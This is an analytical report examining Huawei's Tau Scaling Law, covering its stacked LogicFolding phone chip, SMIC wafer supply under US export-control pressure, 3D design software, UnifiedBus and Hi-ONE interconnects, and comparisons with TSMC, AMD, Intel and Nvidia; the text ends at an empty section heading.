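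Congress is considering a bill that could affect Huawei more than any control on bonding. The MATCH Act would cover immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer, as well as support for machines already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). The US government would have 150 days to assess whether its allies had adopted comparable rules. If they hadn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

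Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in late November that the bill was much more likely to be adopted soon because it had been tied to the annual US defence bill. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Congress had not decided on the bill by 2 December.

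LogicFolding would not protect Huawei from such a law. SMIC needs DUV machines for both tiers, and a process with so little room for error depends on careful maintenance. Without foreign parts and engineers, SMIC might make fewer wafers or get fewer working dies from each, and every folded chip needs two dies.

Huawei says that the new chip has no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). That claim does not cover the machines used to make the chip.

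### How many chips can SMIC make?

Huawei has shipped 100 million Kirin chips since 2023, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei LogicFolding* (2026), or roughly 30 million a year. Nearly all of those chips were flat.

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 450 dies the size of the flat Kirin 9030, or about 525 of the smaller dies used in the folded chip. At a yield of 66%, SMIC would get about 295 flat chips from one wafer, or about 345 folded chips from two wafers bonded together. If the folded chip's yield were 48%, SMIC would get about 255 from the two wafers.

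If the lower die is on N+2, each pair uses only one N+3 wafer. SMIC would then get between 14% fewer and 17% more Kirins from each N+3 wafer than before. The other wafer would come from the older N+2 process, which SMIC has used for Kirin chips since 2023. Splitting the chip between two processes may therefore help Huawei's production volume as much as its chip design.

Huawei would need about 7,000 to 10,000 wafers a month from each process to fold all 30 million Kirins a year. Its AI chips also need N+3. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950 chips in 2026, each with two dies of roughly 400 mm². At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only 30% of dies this large would work, so these chips would take about 4,000 more N+3 wafers a month.

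SMIC is no longer the only possible manufacturer. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction. This could add capacity, although a new factory usually needs time to reach good yields. Wafer supply may not be the main constraint. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Huawei's Xu Songyu said the company was struggling with a shortage of DRAM, the main working memory in phones.

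Epoch AI considers phone chips a sensible place to start because their dies are small and Huawei sells enough phones to learn from mistakes. At the defect density Epoch AI assumes, about half of two-die Kirin stacks would work, compared with only about 1% of stacks made from two 800 mm² dies.

### What does a folded chip cost?

In the May paper, He Tingbo calls the roadmap "in cost terms, economically viable" but gives no figures to support this. Inside Retail noted after the keynote that Huawei had given no cost comparison either.

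The wafer estimates suggest that, if N+2 and N+3 wafers cost the same, the silicon in a folded chip costs roughly 1.7 times as much as in the flat chip at equal yield, and 2.3 times as much at equal defect density. N+2 wafers are probably cheaper, which would lower both numbers, while thinning, bonding and testing would raise them. The folded chip has more transistors, but not enough to offset the higher cost, so each transistor costs more than in the flat chip.

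Huawei's alternative to stacking is a finer process from SMIC. By the usual formula, the folded chip has 175 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 would reach 138 million in a single layer and N+5 would reach 164 million. A flat process would need to be more than two generations beyond N+3 to match the folded chip's density. Assuming equal yields, stacking would be cheaper if one wafer from that process cost more than two of today's wafers plus the bonding. That seems likely, since even N+5 would need power wiring on the back of the wafer.

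Companies that can buy from TSMC have a cheaper way to reach the same density. Epoch AI expects that even if Huawei matches the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031, its chips will still cost more, have lower yields and be less power-efficient than flat 1.4 nm chips.

So far, Huawei has used the folded chip only in its most expensive phones, where it can absorb a higher chip cost. High costs or limited supply could explain this, but phone makers often reserve their newest chip for the top model.

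### Design software for two wafers

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a circuit description into a layout. The software places each cell, routes the wires and checks whether every signal arrives on time. If some paths are too slow, it moves cells or changes wires and checks again. Most EDA tools are designed for layouts with all the cells on one surface.

For a folded circuit, the software must also choose a tier for each cell. A tool that finishes one tier before starting the other can't later move a cell on the first tier to shorten a wire on the second.

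Timing checks also become harder because transistors on the two wafers vary more than those on a single wafer. The wafers can come from different production batches or, as He Tingbo notes, even different process nodes.

Suppose the clock signal takes 100 picoseconds (ps) to reach each of two flip-flops, one on each tier. If one wafer is 10% fast and the other 10% slow, the signal arrives at them 20 ps apart, which is 6% of the folded chip's clock cycle. On a single wafer, both clock paths would tend to be fast or slow together, so the gap would be much smaller.

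The software also has more combinations to check. If each wafer can be slow, typical or fast, a flat chip has three cases, a two-tier chip has nine and a three-tier chip has 27. Designers must repeat these checks at different voltages and temperatures. The factory could reduce the problem by pairing wafers with similar measurements, and Huawei can adjust the clock on finished chips.

The leading EDA companies, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and Huawei can't buy their tools because of the US trade blacklist. The company has designed several generations of Kirin chips without them. But Ahmad and Wagner suggest that China's limited design tools are one reason the Kirin 9030 has only one type of logic cell.

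Peking University presented a prototype 3D chip design tool the day after Huawei's announcement, so its researchers must have started well before then. The tool optimises all the layers together and cut total wire length by 30% in tests on open-source circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture*. Huawei reports a smaller cut of 20% for a typical core, but a commercial phone chip is probably a much harder test.

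Cao (2026) reports in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* that Empyrean, a major Chinese EDA company, has introduced Argus, a physical verification tool for 3D chips. Argus checks whether a finished layout follows the factory's rules and matches the intended circuit. Huawei needs such a tool, but Argus doesn't decide which cells go on which tier. Analysts told Cao that Chinese vendors still have much to do before they can end their American rivals' dominance.

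IEEE's *Co-Design for Heterogeneous Integration* (2026), a chapter of an industry roadmap for advanced packaging, argues that new design methods can succeed only with support from the major EDA companies, because the tools mature as customers use them. Huawei would have to do much of the work of maturing its tools with smaller domestic vendors. However, Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told LaPedus that LogicFolding should be a wake-up call for Western EDA companies, which have been moving in the same direction more slowly.

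He Tingbo says that Huawei's preliminary tools "produce useful results", but she calls better 3D design software the most important investment of the next decade. The first chip may reflect the limits of today's tools, because it puts most of the logic on one die and most of the memory on the other, a division that engineers can largely plan by hand.

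## How does Huawei apply the law to AI computers?

In AI computers, Huawei applies the Tau Scaling Law mainly to the time data takes to travel between chips. It already sells systems with UnifiedBus, its single protocol for linking processors and memory. In September it also announced a system with Hi-ONE, an optical link that sits close to the chip. LogicFolding isn't due in its AI accelerators until about 2030.

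He Tingbo claims that UnifiedBus is about 500 times as fast at accessing remote memory as ordinary internet-style networking, which AI computers avoid for their most urgent traffic. An independent simulation found a gain of about 4.4 times over the faster method that AI computers commonly use.

### Why chips wait for each other

A large AI model doesn't fit in the memory of one accelerator chip, so engineers divide it among many. The chips exchange results after each step, and the next step often can't start until all the results have arrived. Epoch AI notes that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale their arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

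The time to send a message has two parts:

transfer time = latency + message size / bandwidth

Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator can send about 400 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a gigabyte takes 2.5 milliseconds to send, so a latency of 2 microseconds (µs) adds little. A 64-byte message takes 0.16 nanoseconds (ns) to send, so almost all of its transfer time is latency. The sending time equals the latency at about 800 kilobytes, and for smaller messages, lower latency helps more than more bandwidth.

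Splitting a mixture-of-experts model across many chips produces many small messages, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96% of the messages in such a system are two bytes long.

### Does data account for most of the energy and cost?

In the May paper, He writes that moving data uses over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster and that storing it accounts for over 70% of the system's cost. She gives no source for either figure and doesn't say what counts as movement or storage. Huawei's product data and Epoch AI's price assumptions allow a rough check.

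Huawei says that Hi-ONE saves more than 550 kilowatts in a system of 4,096 chips, or about 134 watts per chip. For comparison, one of Huawei's current accelerator cards draws up to 600 watts. Links between chips evidently use a lot of power, but they alone are unlikely to account for 80%. The 80% figure is more plausible if it also includes data moving within each chip and to and from its memory.

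The 70% cost figure looks high for the accelerator alone. The Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of fast memory. At $15 per gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative, that memory would cost $2,160, or 11% of the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the chip. Memory would have to cost almost $100 per gigabyte to reach 70%. But the $20,000 is a selling price, and a complete system also has main memory and disks, so the share for a whole cluster could be much higher.

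### Reading another machine's memory

Fast data-centre networks commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Li (2026), in *OpenURMA*, explains why even this takes about 2 µs for 64 bytes. The network card sits behind PCIe, the standard connection for add-in devices, and each read crosses PCIe four times:

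1. The processor writes a request into its own memory and alerts the card.
2. The card fetches the request.
3. The card sends it over the network, receives the data and writes a completion notice into the processor's memory.
4. The processor checks for the notice and fetches it.

These crossings take about 1.5 µs, while the network itself takes about 0.2.

UnifiedBus moves the network controller onto the processor's own on-chip bus. The processor reads remote memory with the same kind of load instruction it uses for local memory. The controller turns the instruction into a packet, and the response goes straight into the processor. The instruction must wait for the response, so this method suits only short reads and writes. Larger transfers still go through a queue.

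The controller can sit there because it needs much less memory than an RDMA card. The card stores about 512 bytes for every pair of local application and remote endpoint, so 1,024 of each would require 537 megabytes, far more than fits on the card. UnifiedBus keeps one set of records for applications and another for remote machines, which reduces the total to about 110 kilobytes.

Programs can also let packets arrive out of order. When chips add up their results during training, for example, the order of the additions doesn't matter, so one late packet doesn't have to hold up the others.

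*Co-Fabric* (2026), a proposal for another such link, describes the usual choice between bus-style and network-style links. Bus-style links are fast and let chips address each other's memory directly, but only within a limited group. Network-style links reach further, but each message needs extra software and packaging. UnifiedBus is Huawei's attempt to combine the advantages of both.

### What "500×" compares

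He Tingbo reports that delay fell from "tens of microseconds" to about 100 ns. A 500-fold reduction implies a starting point of 50 µs, which she describes as typical of TCP/IP, the internet's general-purpose protocols.

Li came closest to an independent test by simulating UnifiedBus, based on Huawei's public specification, and RDMA under the same assumptions. The RDMA model's write latency was within 5% of the published figure for a commercial Nvidia network card. In the simulations, UnifiedBus took about 500 ns to fetch 64 bytes, and RDMA took 2,186 ns.

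| Method | Time for a small remote read | Compared with Huawei's 100 ns | Compared with Li's 500 ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP, as implied by He Tingbo | 50,000 ns | 500× | 100× |
| RDMA, simulated | 2,186 ns | 22× | 4.4× |
| UnifiedBus, simulated | about 500 ns | 5× | – |

Like UnifiedBus, Nvidia's NVLink lets accelerators read each other's memory directly. He Tingbo names NVLink as part of the chain that UnifiedBus replaces but gives no latency for it. Traffic among the 72 chips that NVLink joins in one rack has no TCP/IP delay to remove.

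Distance also limits the claim. Light takes about 5 ns to travel a metre of optical fibre, so a signal can go at most 10 metres and back in 100 ns, even if the electronics add no delay. The full-size Atlas 950, one of Huawei's AI systems, has 160 cabinets, and many pairs of them would be more than 10 metres apart. Over the 100 metres that Hi-ONE can reach, the fibre alone adds 1,000 ns to a round trip. This raises Li's two results to about 1,500 and 3,200 ns, which cuts the advantage over RDMA from 4.4 times to 2.1 times.

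The 100 ns figure may describe one direction, a very short link or only part of the journey, or it may be a loose translation. Elsewhere in the May paper, He Tingbo writes "hundreds of nanoseconds", which fits Li's result. Developing Telecoms' *Huawei launches open-access SuperPoD architecture and products* reports "hundred-nanosecond-level" latency for a general-purpose server system, not an AI one.

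The effect on users depends on how often chips wait for messages. For example, a model that produces 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second takes 20 milliseconds per token. If each token requires 120 exchanges, one after another, waiting takes up 30% of that time with TCP/IP, at 50 µs per exchange. RDMA cuts this to 1.3%, and UnifiedBus, at 500 ns per exchange, to 0.3%. Switching from TCP/IP to RDMA provides nearly all the benefit here. UnifiedBus matters more for systems that produce tokens much faster or exchange messages more often.

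### One protocol, several networks

Huawei calls a group of accelerators that work as one computer a SuperPoD. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) compares the sizes of several such groups, which range from 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 to 4,096 in one of Google's. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384.

CloudMatrix 384, a deployed system that uses UnifiedBus, has 48 servers with eight Ascend 910C chips each. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), its UnifiedBus network puts the memory of all processors and accelerators into a single address space, so any chip can reach the memory of any other. Chips can move small pieces of data with memory instructions, or up to several gigabytes at a time with copying circuits.

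But Epoch AI warns against taking "one protocol" literally, because the same system has three networks: UnifiedBus, RDMA and conventional Ethernet. The newer Ascend 960 systems don't always use UnifiedBus between SuperPoDs either. 杨 (2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, reports that Huawei connects several SuperPoDs with either UnifiedBus or RoCE, a form of RDMA that runs over Ethernet.

Even with a common protocol, some chips are farther apart than others. Nvidia's rack lets all 72 chips send at their full 900 gigabytes per second at once. CloudMatrix 384 does the same for 384 chips at about 400 gigabytes per second each. Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips, so it designed the Atlas 950 in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes per second into the network, but data for a distant chip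 shares links with other traffic.

Delay in such a system depends heavily on where the software places each part of a model. Epoch AI writes that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge this, such as the bandwidth between any two chips or between the two halves of the system.

Huawei has since presented smaller versions. In July, *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) described an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, the size of a single pod in the original design. The Atlas 960E, launched in September, has up to 4,096 chips, while the 2025 plan for the Atlas 960 had 15,488. Smaller systems need fewer long links, though Huawei may have had other reasons for shrinking them, such as chip supply.

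### Hi-ONE: light close to the chip

Electrical signals weaken as they travel along copper, especially at high data rates. Sending them further takes more power and more complex circuits to recover the data. Conventional optical modules plug into the edge of a server, so the signal has to cross the circuit board before the module converts it to light.

Hi-ONE makes the conversion next to the chip's package, an arrangement called near-packaged optics. He Tingbo writes that this shortens the electrical distance from about 100 cm to 5 cm and extends the reach between panels from under a metre to 100 metres. In May she gave the capacity as 8 terabits per second (Tb/s), enough to match the UnifiedBus links of one AI chip. *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's accelerators, lists 72 lanes of 112 gigabits per second each for the Ascend 950, which is about 8 Tb/s in total.

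The production version is slightly slower. newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026) gives 7.2 Tb/s, and LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Unveils the Industry’s First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (2026) reports 36 channels, which makes 200 gigabits per second for each. (LiveNews.co.nz writes "TB/s", or terabytes, which would be eight times too much.)

He Tingbo argues that copper becomes "physically impractical" at several terabits per second per chip, but this is true only over longer distances. Nvidia's current racks use copper at 7.2 terabits (900 gigabytes) per second per chip. Huawei needs optical links sooner because it spreads its weaker chips over many more racks.

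Moving the conversion closer saves little travel time, because signals take only several nanoseconds to cover the 95 cm it removes. More of the saving in time and power probably comes from simpler electronics. Optical modules often have a digital signal processor that cleans up the signal. Hi-ONE uses simpler analogue circuits instead, and Huawei designed UnifiedBus to tolerate the extra errors.

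He Tingbo doesn't give the error rate, but at an assumed rate of one wrong bit in 100 million, an 8 Tb/s link has 80,000 errors a second. With 256-byte packets, only about one in 49,000 is damaged, so resending those uses almost no bandwidth. But each resend takes at least one more round trip. If a training step needs a million packets, about 20 arrive late, and thousands of chips may have to wait for the last one. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* counts error correction and retransmission among the choices that determine how long an operation takes.

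In the Atlas 960E, 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 optical modules that each carry 800 gigabits per second. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules. The larger number fits better because 48,000 modules carry 38.4 petabits per second in total, close to the Hi-ONE units' 39.6. Huawei also says that the system runs twice as long without a fault and is available 99.8% of the time, which means almost 18 hours of downtime a year.

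### The edge problem

In today's AI accelerators, memory stacks and high-speed links line the edges of the logic die. Compute grows with the die's area, but the space for these connections grows only with its perimeter. He Tingbo calls this the N²-vs-N dilemma, where N is the length of a side.

The Ascend 950DT can do about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and read 4 terabytes per second from memory, so it can do about 250 operations for every byte it reads. The table starts with a hypothetical die that has these speeds and 14 mm sides, then doubles the length of the sides.

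| | 14 mm sides | 28 mm sides | 28 mm sides, memory on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 196 mm² | 784 mm² | 784 mm² |
| Edge | 56 mm | 112 mm | 112 mm |
| Trillion operations per second | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 16 TB/s |
| Operations per byte | 250 | 500 | 250 |

The larger die has to do twice as many operations with each byte it reads, or its arithmetic units will wait for data. If engineers bond the memory directly above or below the logic, contacts can cover the whole face of the die, so bandwidth grows with the die's area.

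He Tingbo's 3D folding would do the same for power and data links. Voltage regulators built into the package would supply power through the back of the die, and Hi-ONE would carry the data links. She doesn't explain how a Hi-ONE module 5 cm away frees the edge of the die, since electrical signals still have to leave the die to reach it.

Folding only the logic makes the problem worse, because two equal tiers have the same compute as the flat die but edges that are 29% shorter. Memory, power and links would have to share the outer surfaces of the stack with the cooling system, and a stacked accelerator is already harder to cool.

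Engineers can also raise the bandwidth of each millimetre of edge, so the edge is less of a fixed limit than in the N² argument. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's memory bandwidth rises from 8 terabytes per second on its Blackwell chips to 22 on the next generation, Rubin. Both generations keep their memory beside the logic.

### The Ascend roadmap

| Accelerator | Date | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | LogicFolding |
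|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | about 1,000 | No |
| Ascend 960 | first and third quarters of 2027 | 2,000 | No |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4,000 | No |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | not given | No |
| Ascend 990 | around 2030 | not given | Yes |

TrendForce reports that the July version of He Tingbo's paper keeps the date for the Ascend 990. Huawei has moved the first Ascend 960 forward by three quarters from its 2025 plan.

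Most of the planned gain before 2030 will probably come from more silicon rather than shorter delays. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to use SMIC's N+4 process, which would raise density by only about 20%. To quadruple the Ascend 950's performance, Huawei will need larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. Nvidia's Feynman chips are expected to ship in 2028 with two layers of logic, made on a much finer process. If they do, Huawei will lose any head start in folding.

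Systems with UnifiedBus are already in wide use. Huawei (2025) reported delivering more than 300 of its 384-chip systems that year, and by September 2026 it had deployed over 1,000 SuperPoDs with the Ascend 910C. If each had the full 384 chips, they would contain about 384,000 in total. That is plausible, since *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that Huawei would make 653,000 of these chips in 2025 alone.

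Huawei scheduled a cloud service based on the Ascend 950 to launch on 30 September in China and 30 November worldwide, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster with the 950DT version started work in China for foreign customers in mid-November and cost about $150 million.

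### How much computing power does Huawei have?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. On paper, their combined computing power equals that of 880,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip from 2022 that Epoch AI uses as a unit. Nvidia's production for the year comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times as much.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the accelerators and which US rules restrict. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Neither UnifiedBus nor Hi-ONE removes that shortage.

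One of Huawei's largest sites is a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, based partly on satellite images. The site's computing power is about 9% of what Huawei will produce this year. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Faster links can help Huawei get more work from its chips, but only by reducing the time the chips spend waiting. If its accelerators did useful work 40% of the time and better links raised that to 80%, its effective output would double. Nvidia's 26-fold lead in production would then shrink to 13-fold, if Nvidia's systems did not improve. Even if Huawei's chips never waited, their output would be only 2.5 times what it was at 40%, and any further gain would have to come from faster chips or more of them.

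## Is the law an alternative to Moore's Law, or what the industry already does?

For Huawei, the Tau Scaling Law is an alternative to moving to a finer manufacturing process, because the company can't buy access to one. Companies that can use TSMC's factories already stack chips and shorten connections while continuing to shrink transistors. Huawei is ahead of them mainly in how closely it spaces the contacts between the two tiers of a stacked chip. Its contacts are 1.5 µm apart, compared with about 9 µm in the first hybrid-bonded processors from AMD and Intel.

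In October, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm, the American designer of phone chips, would license the patents behind LogicFolding. Qualcomm says this is inaccurate.

### Was Moore's Law about time?

He Tingbo argues that Moore's Law was "never fundamentally about geometry", because smaller transistors were useful only for the time they saved. She therefore advises that investment follow τ instead of nodes.

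The argument fits processors up to about 2005, while each generation still ran at a higher clock speed. After Dennard scaling ended, chipmakers used most of their extra transistors for more cores and larger caches. This let a chip do more at once but did not make each signal much faster. The Kirin 9050 Pro gained most of its graphics and AI performance this way. In storage chips, shrinking mainly increased capacity, which lets a phone hold more photos even if it reads them no faster.

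He Tingbo could answer that a chip that does more at once also finishes a whole job sooner. That is often true, but then adding transistors counts as τ scaling too, and following her law means doing much the same as following Moore's. A company with access to EUV lithography could follow the Tau Scaling Law and still spend most of its money on the next node, if that were the cheapest way to cut delay.

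She also writes that the era of optimising each level separately, "with timing emerging as a residual", is over. This is an odd description of chip design, where engineers have checked every path against the clock for decades. It more fairly describes how teams work together, since a circuit designer and a network engineer rarely share a delay budget.

Ren Zhengfei makes a smaller claim for the law, which he called "a viable road" and Huawei's only way forward in remarks in July. He said that tens of thousands of employees had spent six years on this route. According to Cao, the remarks were Ren's first public endorsement of the law. Huawei posted them on its staff intranet, and they also serve as the preface to a book on the company's management by Tian Tao, a Huawei consultant.

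### An old idea that was too hot and too expensive

Hutcheson, of TechInsights, wrote in June that there was "little new here". He compares shrinking transistors to dividing a ranch into ever smaller building plots, and stacking to putting up an apartment block. He says the industry has mostly stopped short of stacking, except in high-bandwidth memory. In his view, Huawei has rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding. He names IBM and the Belgian research centre imec as earlier proponents of stacked logic, and says such ideas have made little progress in five decades because of cost and heat.

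The idea is old. In *Die Stacking (3D) Microarchitecture* (2006), Bryan Black and colleagues at Intel simulated a high-performance processor split across two stacked dies. It was 15% faster than the flat version and used 15% less power, but its hottest spot was 14 °C hotter. When they lowered the voltage until the peak temperatures matched, the stacked version used 34% less power than the flat one and was still 8% faster.

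Huawei reports a 12.7% faster clock, or 41% less power at equal performance. Huawei's and Intel's figures are for very different processors, and Intel's come from a simulation, so their similarity may be partly luck. But Black and colleagues had already described the choice Huawei now faces, between using the saved time to run faster and using it to lower the voltage.

Cost helps explain why chipmakers didn't pursue this sooner. Dividing a processor between two dies and filling both takes about twice the silicon. For most of the past fifty years, a company could get the extra transistors more cheaply by waiting for the next process. Huawei can't do that, so its stacked chip only has to be worth more than another flat chip on the same process, which is an easier test than Intel's managers faced in 2006.

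### What other companies stack

According to Futurum Group's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership*, TSMC's hybrid bonding platform, SoIC, is in high-volume production, and Intel is bringing its own, Foveros Direct, into production on its newest process. The table compares three products that use these platforms with imec's research and Huawei's phone chip.

| Design | What is stacked | Distance between contacts | Are single blocks split? |
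|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 3D V-Cache (SoIC) | Extra L3 cache and a die of CPU cores | 9 µm | Only the L3 cache |
| AMD MI300X, an AI accelerator (SoIC) | Compute dies on dies with cache and input/output circuits | 9 µm | No |
| Intel Clearwater Forest, a server processor (Foveros Direct) | CPU cores on dies with L3 cache | 9 µm | No |
| imec CMOS 2.0 (research) | Layers with different functions, each on its own process | 0.4 µm on test wafers | Yes, in the proposal |
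| Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro | Most execution units above their caches | 1.5 µm | Yes, mainly logic from memory |

At a pitch of 9 µm, about 12,300 contacts fit on a square millimetre. Huawei's 444,000 are 36 times as many. The 9 µm pitch is good enough for an L3 cache, but splitting the core itself takes many more connections, and signals have less time to cross them.

AMD does split one block, the L3 cache, between two dies. The extra die adds 64 megabytes to the 32 already beside the cores, and the processor uses them as a single cache. In 2024 AMD moved the extra die underneath the cores so that the cores would be closer to the cooler. Huawei chose the same order for the Kirin.

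In 2024, TSMC published a plan to reduce SoIC's pitch to 3 µm by 2027, which would give a quarter of Huawei's current contact density. Futurum Group considers Huawei's bonding more aggressive than anything TSMC or Intel has shown in volume production, if Huawei's figures are accurate.

Part of this lead comes from Huawei's choice to bond whole wafers, which makes fine alignment easier than placing separate dies, as TSMC and Intel do for these products. TSMC and Intel also have to serve many customers with different needs, as Futurum Group points out, while Huawei applies its method selectively within one chip that it controls completely.

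imec's proposal is the closest to LogicFolding. CMOS is the standard way of building circuits from transistors, and under CMOS 2.0 designers would divide a chip into layers by function, such as fast logic, dense logic and memory. A factory would make each layer on the process that suits it best and bond the layers so closely that they work as one circuit. The 0.4 µm pitch on imec's test wafers is already finer than the 0.48 µm in Huawei's long-term plan, but test wafers are much simpler than working processors. If Geekerwan is right that the Kirin has an N+3 die on top of an N+2 die, Huawei is selling an early and fairly coarse version of the same idea.

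### What Huawei can claim as new

Huawei appears to be the first company to mass-produce a phone processor whose cores are split between two bonded dies. Hybrid bonding was already common in phones. Sony has used it in camera sensors since 2016 to join a wafer of light-sensitive pixels to a wafer of circuits. A processor is harder to stack because it gives off more heat and a core has to get its data from the L1 cache within a few clock cycles.

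Moving L1 and L2 caches under a core goes a step further than AMD's stacked L3 cache. Placing any gate on either tier would be a bigger change, but it can't be confirmed from the teardowns that Huawei has done this.

Huawei also claims that giving all engineering teams a shared target is new. Futurum Group calls the law the most theoretically coherent account so far of what comes after Moore's Law. But He Tingbo's September paper lists "system-technology co-optimization" as a keyword. That is the industry's existing name for designing processes, chips and systems together, and imec was using it long before Huawei announced the law. Huawei's own contribution is choosing delay as the common unit.

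IMD's *Huawei’s innovation strategy as old rules stop working* (2026), by the business professor Mark Greeven, argues that the novelty is in how Huawei organised the work. Greeven says Huawei combined known techniques and got its hardware, software and supply teams to pursue one goal, and that competitors can't copy this coordination by buying a component. This is plausible, since Huawei had to coordinate chip design, wafer bonding and its own software to produce the Kirin. But organisational skill is hard to measure from outside, and Greeven's evidence includes Huawei's own count of 381 chips.

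### Rivals can fold too

According to IMD, a senior industry source told Caixin that the whole industry will inevitably move toward the Tau approach as Moore's Law slows, and that China was forced to do so early. Other companies' plans, such as Nvidia's two-layer chips, partly support this. But the rest of the industry is stacking chip layers while continuing to shrink transistors, whereas Huawei is mostly stacking instead of shrinking.

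TSMC's customers can also fold their chips, which limits how far folding can close Huawei's gap. As long as TSMC's best process is about twice as dense as SMIC's, two of Huawei's tiers can roughly match one of TSMC's. If TSMC's customers also use two tiers, Huawei needs about four to match them.

The same applies to speed. In the simple model of a flat Kirin core, wires take 137 picoseconds (ps) of each clock cycle and everything else takes 227. Suppose a rival's finer process cuts "everything else" by a quarter, to 170 ps, and leaves the wire delay unchanged. If folding reduces wire delay by 30% for both companies, the clock cycles are:

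| | Huawei | Rival | Rival's lead in clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither folds | 364 ps | 307 ps | 19% |
| Only Huawei folds | 323 ps | 307 ps | 5% |
| Both fold | 323 ps | 266 ps | 21% |

In this example, Huawei gets close to its rival only while the rival's chips stay flat. Once both companies fold their chips, the rival's lead is slightly larger than before, because wires take up a larger share of its cycle, so folding helps it more. Wires on a finer process also tend to have higher resistance, which would increase the rival's benefit from folding.

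Rivals may still have good reasons to wait. Finer processes tend to produce more heat per square millimetre, which makes folding a fast core riskier, and folding would also take two expensive wafers instead of one. A company that can get enough speed from its next process has little reason to accept either problem, so Huawei could have the only folded phone processor for some time.

### What could narrow the gap

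A better process would help most directly, but SMIC has little room left to shrink transistors with DUV. Futurum Group expects TSMC and Intel to keep their process lead throughout its forecast period. Adding tiers faster than rivals would help with density, although each tier adds heat and lowers yield.

Huawei could gain more speed from better core design. If the folded Kirin's fastest core did as much work per clock cycle as the one in Apple's M5, Apple's lead would fall from about 2.4 times to 1.5 times. A core that does more per cycle usually needs more transistors, and a second tier provides room for them. Apple's finer process makes such a core easier to run within a phone's power limit, so Huawei may not be able to fully match Apple's core.

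The gap would also narrow if TSMC's progress slowed. He Tingbo expects the whole industry to reach the limit that Huawei reached six years ago. If she is right, skill at stacking will become more important relative to a lead in process technology, and Huawei will already have experience mass-producing folded processors. That advantage depends partly on software. Hutcheson, though sceptical, says the biggest unknown is how far China's chip design software has advanced, and that it could become a major disruptive force.

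### How people received the law

Investors pushed up SMIC's shares before anyone outside Huawei could test a folded chip. Chinese state media have mostly repeated He Tingbo's larger claim. China Daily's *Tau Scaling Law to rewrite rules for chip performance growth* (2026) appeared two weeks after Ren denied that Huawei wanted to replace anything.

In that article, Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, Liao Heng, sounds closer to Ren than to the headline. Liao said Western companies have roadmaps for years ahead because they can use ASML's machines, while Huawei had to find a more creative approach. Liao also expected the world to understand how much the law helps once research firms had dissected the phone chip.

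Foreign reactions were more mixed. DIGITIMES described chip experts around the world as split, then published *Huawei's Tau Law stirs debate over China's post-Moore's Law chip path* (2026) in early June. Nvidia's Jensen Huang praised stacking but did not see it as a threat to TSMC. Hutcheson blamed some of the excitement on social-media influencers who present every Chinese advance as a secret weapon.

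He Tingbo has asked other companies to join in. "No single company can independently find all the answers," she said in the keynote, according to Evertiq. Futurum Group sees two obstacles. The design tools don't yet exist at the scale Huawei needs, and export restrictions limit Huawei's work with Western suppliers of tools and circuit designs. The law could therefore succeed within China but remain incompatible with the supply chain that TSMC, Intel and Nvidia share.

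### What did Qualcomm license?

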